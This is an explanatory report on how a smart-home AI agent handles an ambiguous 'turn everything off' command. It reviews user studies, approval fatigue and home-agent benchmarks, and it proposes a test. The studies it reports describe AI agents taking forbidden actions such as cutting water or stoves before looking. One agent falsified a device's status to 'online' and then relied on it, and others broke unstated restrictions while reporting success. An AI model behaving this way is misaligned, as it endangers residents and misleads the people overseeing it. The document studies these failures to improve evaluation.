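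People sometimes welcome questions. *Analyzing and Learning from User Interactions* (2020) reports that Kiesel and colleagues studied clarification by voice in 2018 and concluded that people like it when an assistant prompts them. In a study by Zhou and colleagues, 48 people supervised AI agents on long tasks and corrected their mistakes. Of these, 39 preferred to check the work at intermediate points instead of only at the end, and the checks cut the average completion time by about 14% because people caught errors before the agent built on them. An agent can switch off a lamp and a television in a second or two, so a check between them would save little time.

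Speech also makes questions harder to ignore. *Conversational Information Seeking* (2022) notes that someone using a web page can skip a clarifying question and go straight to the results, which may be impossible when speech is the only channel. Users might well also forget the first option in a long spoken question, such as one that names seven devices. In *Query Clarification in Voice Search*, Bahrami (2018) has a slide headed "What was the first option?" and asks whether the number and length of the options affect satisfaction.

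The best evidence on how many questions would be unnecessary comes from an Amazon study, *Deciding Whether to Ask Clarifying Questions in Large-Scale Spoken Language Understanding* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2021). It examined tens of millions of requests that a commercial voice assistant's software had flagged as ambiguous. Only about 23% needed a question, because in the other cases the assistant's first guess satisfied the user. The share was about 61% for requests that broke off early, like "Turn on the", but only 11% when the software couldn't choose between two similar operations.

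A separate model judged satisfaction from what users said and did next. That is reasonable for a wrong song, since people complain at once. But if the assistant had switched off somebody's freezer, the user would have noticed nothing, and the model would probably have counted the request as a success. The 23% shows that questioning every doubtful request would annoy people, but it doesn't show that an assistant can safely carry out a bulk command without asking.

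### When a question makes people less careful

Questions can have a downside that users don't notice. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave 180 people everyday decisions, such as choosing an apartment or a smart lock. An AI assistant asked half of them two questions about their preferences before it answered. Each person saw three answers, two of which broke a stated requirement, for example by proposing a two-week installation when the limit was one week.

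| | No questions | Two questions first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Time spent reading the answer | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Accepted a correct answer unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Accepted a faulty answer unchanged | 39% | 52% |

People who had answered questions were more satisfied and felt that the assistant understood them better. They had some reason to, since it had used their preferences. They accepted more of the correct answers, but they also checked less. Among these people, 60% accepted a faulty answer when the fault concerned a topic the assistant had asked about, compared with 43% when the fault was elsewhere.

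A spoken report about a home is much shorter than these written answers, so the effect may be smaller. If it carries over to speech, a speaker who has just discussed the heating with the agent will be less likely to notice if the agent then gets the heating wrong. The designer should have software check the state of any device the agent asks about rather than rely on the speaker.

### The fiftieth question

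People also pay less attention to a question they have heard many times. Psychologists call this habituation, and researchers have found it with browser warnings and security messages. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) summarizes that work, along with studies in which Android users paid limited attention to permission requests and often didn't understand them. Anthropic calls the equivalent problem with AI agents "approval fatigue".

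Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the largest recent figures. Users of its coding agent approved 97% of permission requests. Most of the requested actions were probably safe, so the approval rate alone isn't proof of carelessness. Anthropic therefore hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one request partway through each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

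The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have cared less than an owner would. Anthropic also had a product decision to defend, since it was replacing these requests with the automated check. Still, the people compared were all in the same artificial conditions, so low stakes don't easily explain the fall from 17% to 5%.

An agent that asked about each of eleven devices every night would reach 50 questions on the fifth night. An agent that asked one question a night would take seven weeks to reach 50. People may habituate more slowly when the questions are a day apart, but no study seems to have tested that in homes.

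According to the same Anthropic article, users rejected 39% of the coding agent's plans for whole tasks, compared with 3% of its requests about single actions. People can reject a plan just because they prefer another one, so attention doesn't explain the whole gap. But the gap suggests that users would think more about "I'll turn off these four and leave the rest on" than about a series of separate confirmations.

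Software developers aren't typical householders, but Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, studied 113 people from outside the software industry. They supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a lounge pass or reading private messages. One group had to approve or reject every action, which took 142 seconds, or about eight seconds per action. They still approved 40% of the unrequested actions. The other two groups saw fewer requests, and approved 46% and 67% of the unrequested actions they were asked about.

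Fatigue can't explain all of this, because the group with the most requests approved the smallest share. Some participants may have liked the extra actions, such as a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which nearly everyone approved. Participants also had no real money or data at stake.

The wording of an approval request also matters. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of AI agents mishandling files. In 80 of them the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the request showed a command without explaining its effect. "Turn off Plug 3?" also fails to explain the effect. "Plug 3 has been drawing power in bursts all day, like a freezer. Turn it off?" gives the speaker information to base a decision on.

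Fatigue is also a problem for agents that learn from answers. Salerno and colleagues, who interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115, advise against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference. If a tired speaker says "yes" to everything for a month, an agent that stores the answers may wrongly infer that the household wants the computer off every night.

### The five approaches at these prices

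The next table applies the invented numbers to the lamp, freezer, computer, heating and Plug 3 together.

| What the agent does | Expected loss |
| --- | --- |
| Switches off all five | 369 |
| Switches off all except the freezer and heating, which are on an exemption list | 34 |
| Follows the speaker's likelier wish for each device, leaving ties on | 25 |
| Refuses and leaves everything on | 7.4 |
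| Switches off only the lamp, after weighing the losses | 6.4 |
| Does the same, and the speaker corrects any mistakes | 0.6, plus the time to hear a report |
| Switches off the lamp and settles the rest with one reliable question | 0.3 |

Literal obedience does by far the worst here, and it would still do worst at any plausible value of c. In a home with three lamps and a television, though, it would lose almost nothing, and asking any question would cause more trouble than it prevented.

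An agent that considers only what the speaker probably wants does worse than one that refuses the command. About three-quarters of the first agent's loss comes from Plug 3, which it switches off because the speaker probably wants it off. It needs to consider a and b as well as q, and when it does, it switches off only the lamp.

Asking is best if the answer is reliable. If 12% of answers are wrong and the agent obeys them, the expected loss rises from 0.3 to about 23. The agent should therefore ask rarely, combine its doubts into one question, and word it so that an automatic "yes" is the safe answer. For example, "I'll leave the heating on because of the frost, all right?" is safer than "Shall I turn off the heating?"

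Partial execution has a slightly higher loss than asking when the speaker is alert, but a lower one when they aren't. If they ignore the report, the computer and the heating stay on and the loss is 6.4. If the agent asks instead and they say "yes" to a badly worded question without listening, the pipes may freeze. Horvitz recommended something similar when software is uncertain, "doing less" but doing it correctly. When LookOut couldn't determine the day of a meeting, it opened the calendar at the right week and left the rest to the user.

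Refusal looks better in the table than it would in the example home because none of the table's five devices is dangerous to leave on. If the household also has the space heater, with q at 0.95, a at 1 and b at 100, refusing brings a total loss of 102. The agent that weighs the losses switches the heater off, so its total hardly changes.

More than half of the exemption list's loss of 34 comes from Plug 3, which nobody thought to exempt. If the agent instead had a list of the devices that "everything" may turn off, with only the lamp on it, the loss would fall to 6.4. Careful weighing gives the same loss but requires a calculation at bedtime.

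But owners may not write such firm lists. One group in Yan's study set rules in advance for four kinds of action, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions the agent asked about. The 16 "never" rules blocked every action they covered. A setup screen for a home agent could leave out "ask" for the freezer and the concentrator, because choosing it only postpones the decision until the owner is tired.

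## Whether agents can tell which devices matter and when to ask

In the calculations above, the agent was given the probability that the speaker wants each device off and the harm a mistake would do. In a real home, it has to estimate both using only the command, a list of device names and whatever the sensors report. If it mistakes the oxygen concentrator for an air purifier, it could do the arithmetic correctly and still switch the concentrator off.

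No benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule) seems to test what an agent does when somebody says "turn everything off" in a home with a freezer or medical equipment. The evidence comes from tests of related abilities, such as handling vague requests, turning down impossible ones and asking about missing information. Some of the best-known scores are for models from 2024, so it matters which models the researchers tested.

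### Vague requests in small and large homes

*SMH-Bench*, from June 2026, has the most useful scores. It covers 13 models and 1,100 tasks. The small homes have five or six devices on average, the medium ones have 35, and the largest has 135 devices in 31 rooms. After most tasks, the simulator compares the home's state with the goal, and the model fails if it changed any device that the task didn't call for. This catches side effects, but because the scoring is pass or fail, stopping a fan by mistake counts against a model as much as unlocking a door.

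The set includes 150 ambiguous requests, such as "The room is too dark", "I am going to rest for a while", and a request to heat up lunch that leaves out the cooking time. For these, the model has to find a sensible action or ask. Each model tried the tasks in two ways. In the first, it got a full description of the home and gave one answer. In the second, it got only a list of rooms and devices but could look up their states and operate them step by step.

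| Model | Ambiguous requests, one answer | Ambiguous requests, able to query the home |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 73% | 92% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 61% | 91% |
| GPT-5.4 | 78% | 85% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 65% | 85% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 47% | 69% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 61% | 52% |

Of the 13 models, only MiniMax M2.7 did worse when it could query the home. The gains are a little surprising, because the models already had the state of every device when they gave a single answer. Querying the home may have helped them focus on the relevant devices. Some of the gain probably comes from formatting, though, because the single answers had to follow a strict format. More than a fifth of Claude Sonnet 4.6's errors on those answers were failed requests or output that the software couldn't read.

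Bigger homes were harder, especially for tasks that involved several devices at once. These scores are for models that could query the home:

| Model | All tasks, small homes | All tasks, largest home | Multi-device tasks, small homes | Multi-device tasks, largest home |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90% | 79% | 95% | 74% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 88% | 79% | 94% | 66% |
| GPT-5.4 | 85% | 71% | 89% | 64% |
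| DeepSeek V3.2 | 86% | 58% | 81% | 14% |

The multi-device tasks most resemble "turn everything off", so this result is bad news for a household that keeps adding devices. Results on ambiguous requests were less consistent. GPT-5.4 scored 92% in the small homes and 77% in the largest, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 93% in both. The largest home had only 30 ambiguous tasks, so each one changes the score by about three percentage points.

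*SMH-Bench* also counts how often four models made the wrong choice between acting and asking. The counts cover only the runs with a single answer, and the percentages are shares of each model's errors, not of its tasks.

| Model | Asked when it should have acted | Acted when it should have asked |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 33 (25%) | 32 (24%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 14 (5%) | 46 (18%) |
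| GPT-5.4 | 60 (28%) | 25 (12%) |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 85 (21%) | 26 (6%) |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 skipped a necessary question about three times as often as it asked a needless one, and GPT-5.4 did roughly the opposite. Needless questions would be the more annoying habit in a home with three lamps and a television, but skipping necessary ones would be more dangerous in the example home. A designer who tunes a prompt's wording on one model therefore can't assume it will suit another.

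### Impossible requests

*HomeBench* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 models on commands for simulated homes with at least 47 devices. Some commands named a device or function that didn't exist, and the model was supposed to return an error for that part. The table shows how often the models got the whole command right. "With examples" means the prompt included four sample commands with correct answers.

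| Command | GPT-4o | GPT-4o with examples | o3-mini with examples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One device, valid | 47% | 74% | 84% |
| One device, invalid | 79% | 87% | 88% |
| Several devices, all valid | 14% | 46% | 58% |
| Several devices, all invalid | 0% | 62% | 64% |
| Several devices, some invalid | 2% | 23% | 38% |

The 0% understates GPT-4o's ability. It scored 55 out of 100 on the same commands when given credit for each correct operation. Four examples also raised the 0% to 62%, which suggests that GPT-4o had trouble with the expected form of the answer as well as with the homes. All these models date from early 2025 or before, and a model released in late 2026 would probably score much higher.

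The last row is the most relevant to partial execution. Its commands covered about six devices on average, and the model had to operate the ones that existed and flag the rest. Jin and colleagues improved performance on this kind of task by adding a rule-based check after the model. In their example, a user asks to turn on a bedroom lamp, set a kitchen dehumidifier to 50% and lock the front door, but the home has no dehumidifier. The agent turns on the lamp, locks the door and reports the missing device. It rejected 87% of HomeBench's invalid commands.

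Their check confirms that the room exists, the device is in it, and the device has the requested function. In the example home, the freezer's smart plug and the concentrator's plug would both pass on all three counts. A high score on invalid commands shows that an agent can recognize what it can't do, but "turn everything off" is difficult because the agent can do nearly all of it.

*SimuHome* (Seo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 models on 600 tasks, half of them infeasible. GPT-5.1, the newest model, recognized and explained the problem in 92% of infeasible requests that named a device and a setting, but in only 50% of those where the user hinted at what they wanted. Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in 72% and 56%, respectively. Each percentage is based on 50 tasks.

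GPT-4.1 often identified the problem with an indirect request but then did something else. For example, when a user wanted a warmer kitchen and the kitchen had no heat pump, it turned on the one in the living room. Letting GPT-4.1 ask questions and correcting it after failures raised its success rate on feasible indirect requests only from 44% to at most 54%.

The simulator's error messages helped more. In over 40% of the successful tasks with explicit commands, the agent first sent an invalid command and then fixed it. With scheduled commands, the simulator confirmed the schedule without checking whether the commands would work, and the agents rarely noticed their own mistakes. Switching off a freezer is even harder to catch as a mistake, because the controller correctly reports success and the agent has no reason to reconsider.

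The scheduling results are also relevant to the desktop computer, which should shut down only after its job is done. Seo and colleagues tested models on similar requests, such as turning off the kitchen lights when the dishwasher finishes. GPT-5.1 got 72% of these right and GPT-4.1 got 46%. GPT-5.1 took more than two minutes on average, which would be fine for the computer but not for somebody waiting by the front door. Newer models may well be faster and more accurate.

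### Spotting trouble and looking before acting

An agent needs some sense of what a normal night in the house looks like to leave the right devices on. In *SmartBench*, Zou, Yan and colleagues (2026) gave models 4,400 descriptions of homes and asked whether anything was wrong. Half of the homes were normal. The others had a problem, such as the heater and the air conditioner running together or a door left unlocked while everyone was out. Some descriptions were snapshots of 62 devices, and others were logs of events over time.

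| Model | Problems noticed in snapshots | False alarms in snapshots | Problems noticed in logs | False alarms in logs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 85% | 30% | 80% | 59% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86% | 47% | 91% | 78% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 74% | 42% | 59% | 40% |
| GPT-5 | 69% | 5.5% | 49% | 22% |

The false-alarm columns give the share of normal homes in which the model reported a problem. GPT-5 raised the fewest false alarms, but it also wrote some of the normal examples, which may have made it more likely to classify them as normal.

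The models were worse at identifying which devices were at fault. Zou and colleagues scored the overlap between the devices a model identified and the ones actually at fault, where 1 is a perfect match. The best score was 0.49 for snapshots and 0.37 for logs. An agent like this might detect a problem with the command but ask about the wrong device, such as the television. However, the models all date from 2025 or earlier, and adding a few examples to the prompt improved most of their results.

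A test with newer models suggests that the problem has partly changed. *HomeLoop* (ElMallah, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) put six models in charge of a simulated house with networked devices, cameras and a robot. Each model attempted 20 tasks twice. Several tasks begin with the same smoke alarm, which may come from a pan that is about to catch fire, a pan already burning, a resident cooking or a faulty sensor. A leak alarm may mean a burst hose or a spilled watering can.

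The models failed 122 of the 240 runs. In 42 of the failures they did something the task forbade, such as shutting off the water after a spill, and in 16 they left out a necessary action. Astra, the best model, succeeded at 12 of the 20 tasks in each round. But Astra, Gemini Robotics-ER 2 and Luna 6 usually switched off the stove or the water main within a second of the alarm. In 39 of 40 cases they did so before looking at any pictures. When a resident was cooking, Astra turned off the stove at once and identified the cook about 15 seconds later.

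The agent had plenty of time to check a camera, because the pan took 170 seconds after the alarm to ignite. Sonnet 5 and two other models always looked before they turned anything off, and typically acted 17 to 25 seconds after the alarm. Not everyone would call skipping the check a mistake, since a ruined dinner is much less serious than a kitchen fire. ElMallah and colleagues count both as a failed run.

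Caution didn't solve the problem either. Gemma 4 31B never took a forbidden action in the main test, but across that test and the follow-up tests in the same house, it made only one of the 20 emergency calls it should have made. In ten other homes, it took forbidden actions in 15 runs. It turned off the resident's stove in seven of the eight homes that included the cooking task, which it hadn't done in the main test. A household therefore can't rely on a good result from somebody else's home.

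One side result supports putting devices out of an agent's reach. When the researchers cut Astra's access to the networked devices, it passed a spill task that it had failed before, because it could no longer shut off the water. When they told the models what each action cost, Astra passed 10 tasks instead of 12, and in one case left the laundry in the dryer because telling the resident had a lower cost. The difference may be chance, but a designer who tells an agent that questions have a high cost should check that it doesn't simply do less.

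### Devices with a "critical" label

One recent test does count some devices as more important than others. Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez (2026), in *Smart Home Agents Make Capable but Unpredictable Grid Operators*, had nine models run a simulated Home Assistant home before, during and after a power cut. Every device carried a label, "critical" or "non_critical". The critical ones included medical equipment such as a CPAP machine, but also large loads such as a car charger. After the power came back, the score was

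Q = Σ wx / Σ w

where x is 1 if a device is back in its earlier state and 0 if it isn't, and the weight w is higher for critical devices. An agent that restored a lamp but forgot the CPAP machine would therefore lose more than one that did the reverse.

Even with the labels, the agents made serious mistakes. With four hours' warning of the outage, gpt-oss-20b treated a fridge as "non-critical" and switched it off, although it was labelled critical because of the food in it. During the outage, the nine models met on average between 84% and 96% of the critical devices' demand for power.

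The researchers then had software rewrite the prompt. The new prompt helped the agents save the car's battery, but six of the nine models supplied less power to critical devices, with Qwen3.8-27b falling from 84% to 62%. Somebody who tuned a home agent's prompt to save electricity could get a similar result without noticing, unless they also measured the power supplied to critical devices such as the freezer.

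Software that reads every device's state is a good source for the spoken report, as recommended earlier, but only if the agent can't write to those states itself. In another incident, gpt-5-mini couldn't reconnect a television's smart plug after the outage. It sent a message directly to the system that tracks device status, marking the plug as "online", and later treated that status as proof that the plug was working.

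These are mostly small or inexpensive models, and all the results come from variations of one test home. A leading model might well respect the labels, but somebody would still have to write them.

### Agents that carry on with an unclear task

Outside the home, researchers have studied the harm from incomplete instructions for several years. ToolEmu, an early project first released in 2023, used a language model to imitate an agent's tools, so that dangerous mistakes did no real damage. Its models are now too old to be much of a guide to how a home agent would behave. One of its successors, UnderSpecBench, gives agents unclear commands for managing servers. According to *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026), it checks whether agents act on the wrong target or do more than they were asked.

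Huang and colleagues took 48 computer tasks and removed one kind of information at a time or made it vague. They ran five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4 Pro, a total of 20,160 times. When the goal was unclear, the task completion rate fell by 57 percentage points. When a restriction was unclear, such as a ban on opening protected files, completion fell by only 2 points, but the share of runs in which the agent obeyed the restriction fell by 73 points.

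Some of that fall is unavoidable, since nobody can follow an arbitrary rule they haven't heard. An agent would probably do better with "Don't cut off the patient's oxygen", which anyone should know without being told. But the pattern is still worrying for bulk commands, because people notice when an unclear goal leaves an agent stuck, but they may not notice when it breaks an unstated restriction, since it finishes the job and reports success.

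The study also suggests that agents tend to ask at the wrong moments. Huang and colleagues estimated that complete answers to every question the agents asked would have let them finish much of the work they left undone, but would have prevented few of their violations of restrictions. An agent can carry out "Turn everything off" without getting stuck, so it may see no reason to ask.

*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests models on pairs of nearly identical tasks. The agent should act in one task, but a single change in the other means it should refuse or ask. A model scores on a pair only if it gets both tasks right, so always acting or always refusing scores zero. The 17 models tested included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, which were among the newest. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, with 59.5% of the 263 pairs right, and 13 models scored below 50%.

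Some agents acted first and declined afterwards. One could, for instance, cancel a flight and only then notice that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. Similarly, an agent in the example home might switch off the concentrator and then say it isn't sure it should have. Liu and colleagues also found that the ability to hold back was largely independent of the ability to complete tasks, so the models of late 2026 are not necessarily better at holding back just because they are better at everything else.

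### Too few questions, and often the wrong ones

Older agents tended to make up missing details they needed to use a tool, according to *Learning to Ask* (2024), and did better when the prompt told them to ask whenever they met an obstacle. Small models also guess when controlling homes. When Masood and colleagues gave several sizes of Qwen2.5 the command "turn off the light" in a home with two lights, every one turned off the living room light.

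Newer models still rarely ask questions. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) has agents operate a computer for simulated users who leave out some of what they want. On tasks that involved finding information, where users left out the most, GPT-6 Astra asked one in 23% of cases and Claude Opus 5.5 in 12%. No other model asked in more than 5%.

The questions the models did ask were often poor. Of 609 questions from all the models, only 24% were about something the user had left out, while 53% were about something the user had already stated. The rest had nothing to do with what the user wanted. On tasks where the agent had to act, the models asked questions in 78% of cases when the user wanted to review the plan first, compared with 16% when the user told them to go ahead. A sharp "turn everything off" probably sounds more like an instruction to go ahead.

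*From Questions to Decisions* (2026) describes a test of whether agents ask about things that matter. Four leading models had to make plans, such as a schedule for nurses, with some facts missing. Some of the missing facts would change the best plan, while others, worded similarly, would not. The models uncovered 39–52% of the facts that mattered and 32–41% of those that didn't. An agent like this in the example home would be only slightly more likely to learn about the concentrator than about the color of a lamp.

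Asking more questions can mean asking more unhelpful ones. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) tested a database-search agent that was told to ask ten questions about each unclear request. On average, 4.8 of its questions addressed a real gap, 2.9 were about unimportant points, and the user couldn't answer 1.8. When the agent was limited to two questions, most were useful. This supports limiting a home agent to one or two questions, as long as it chooses them well.

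Prompts may not be enough to teach an agent when to ask. Li, Wu and Meng (2026) found in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* that models guided only by a prompt either asked about every request or asked questions too vague to help. They trained a model with two rewards, one for asking at the right time and one for getting useful information. Training for bulk commands would need a third reward, based on the harm that the question prevented.

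Most of these studies use another language model as the user, which probably makes questions look more effective than they are. *From Questions to Decisions* includes a comparison with 19 real people. After an agent proposed a bad plan, 43% of the people's replies left out the fact that would have corrected it, compared with 7% of the simulated user's replies. A tired person at bedtime is unlikely to reply more thoroughly than the people in this comparison.

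### The missing test

None of this directly measures how an agent would handle the command in the example home. The bulk commands in *SMH-Bench* are for lights, and a model has to include every light to pass. Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez give critical devices more weight, but their agent identifies those devices from a label, and its instructions concern an outage. The summary of home benchmarks in *DevicesWorld* (2026) covers impossible commands, scheduling, ambiguity and personal preferences, but doesn't mention counting some mistakes more than others. A lesser-known test may be suitable, but none of the main ones is.

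Somebody could build a test of this from existing parts. The command would always be "turn everything off", and the homes would come in matched pairs, like the tasks in AgentAbstain and the kitchen instructions in AmbiK. Each pair would differ in a single fact.

| What differs | First home | Second home | What a good agent does |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Power use of Plug 3 | Steady, evenings only | In bursts, day and night | Switches it off in the first home, leaves it on in the second |
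| Name of the freezer's plug | "Garage freezer" | "Garage lamp" | Leaves it on in both |
| Weather | Hard frost | July | Leaves the heating on in the first home |
| Concentrator | Patient asleep beside it | Patient away for a month with a portable one | Leaves it on in the first home |
| Devices in the house | All eleven | Three lamps and a television | Switches off everything in the second home, without a question |

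The second row tests whether the agent relies only on names. Every home should appear several times, with accurate, vague, misleading and missing labels. If an agent protects "Garage freezer" but switches off the same appliance when its plug is called "Garage lamp", it is relying almost entirely on labels. The last row prevents an overcautious agent from getting a good score.

The scoring would reuse the earlier a (harm if a device is wrongly off), b (harm if it is wrongly left on) and c (cost of a question). If n is the number of questions, then:

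loss = (sum of a over devices wrongly off) + (sum of b over devices wrongly left on) + c × n

Suppose one agent's only mistake is to switch off the freezer, while another asks two questions and leaves a lamp on. Both would fail a pass-or-fail test. With the invented numbers used earlier, the first agent loses 200 points and the second loses 1.6. Since people will disagree about such numbers, the researchers should publish results for several sets and check whether the ranking of the models changes. They should also report separately how many times an agent turned off the concentrator while the patient needed it.

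They could also have the simulator calculate some of the harm. Seo and colleagues can speed up time in their simulated home, and hazards in the house that ElMallah and colleagues built get worse over time. If a model of a freezer were added, the test could run until morning and then measure the temperature of the food. The result would reflect whether the agent had noticed its mistake at midnight and turned the freezer back on.

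The test should include some users who answer the agent's question correctly, some who answer wrongly, and some who don't answer because they have already left. Simulated users would be enough for most runs if researchers first matched their answers to those of real people. The score should also include the agent's final report, with a penalty for each device it leaves out.

Finally, the test would have to be much larger than those so far. If an agent completes 50 runs without switching off the concentrator, its true error rate could still be as high as about 6%, at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below one in a thousand would take roughly 3,000 runs without a failure, and even that rate is high for a command that somebody gives every night.
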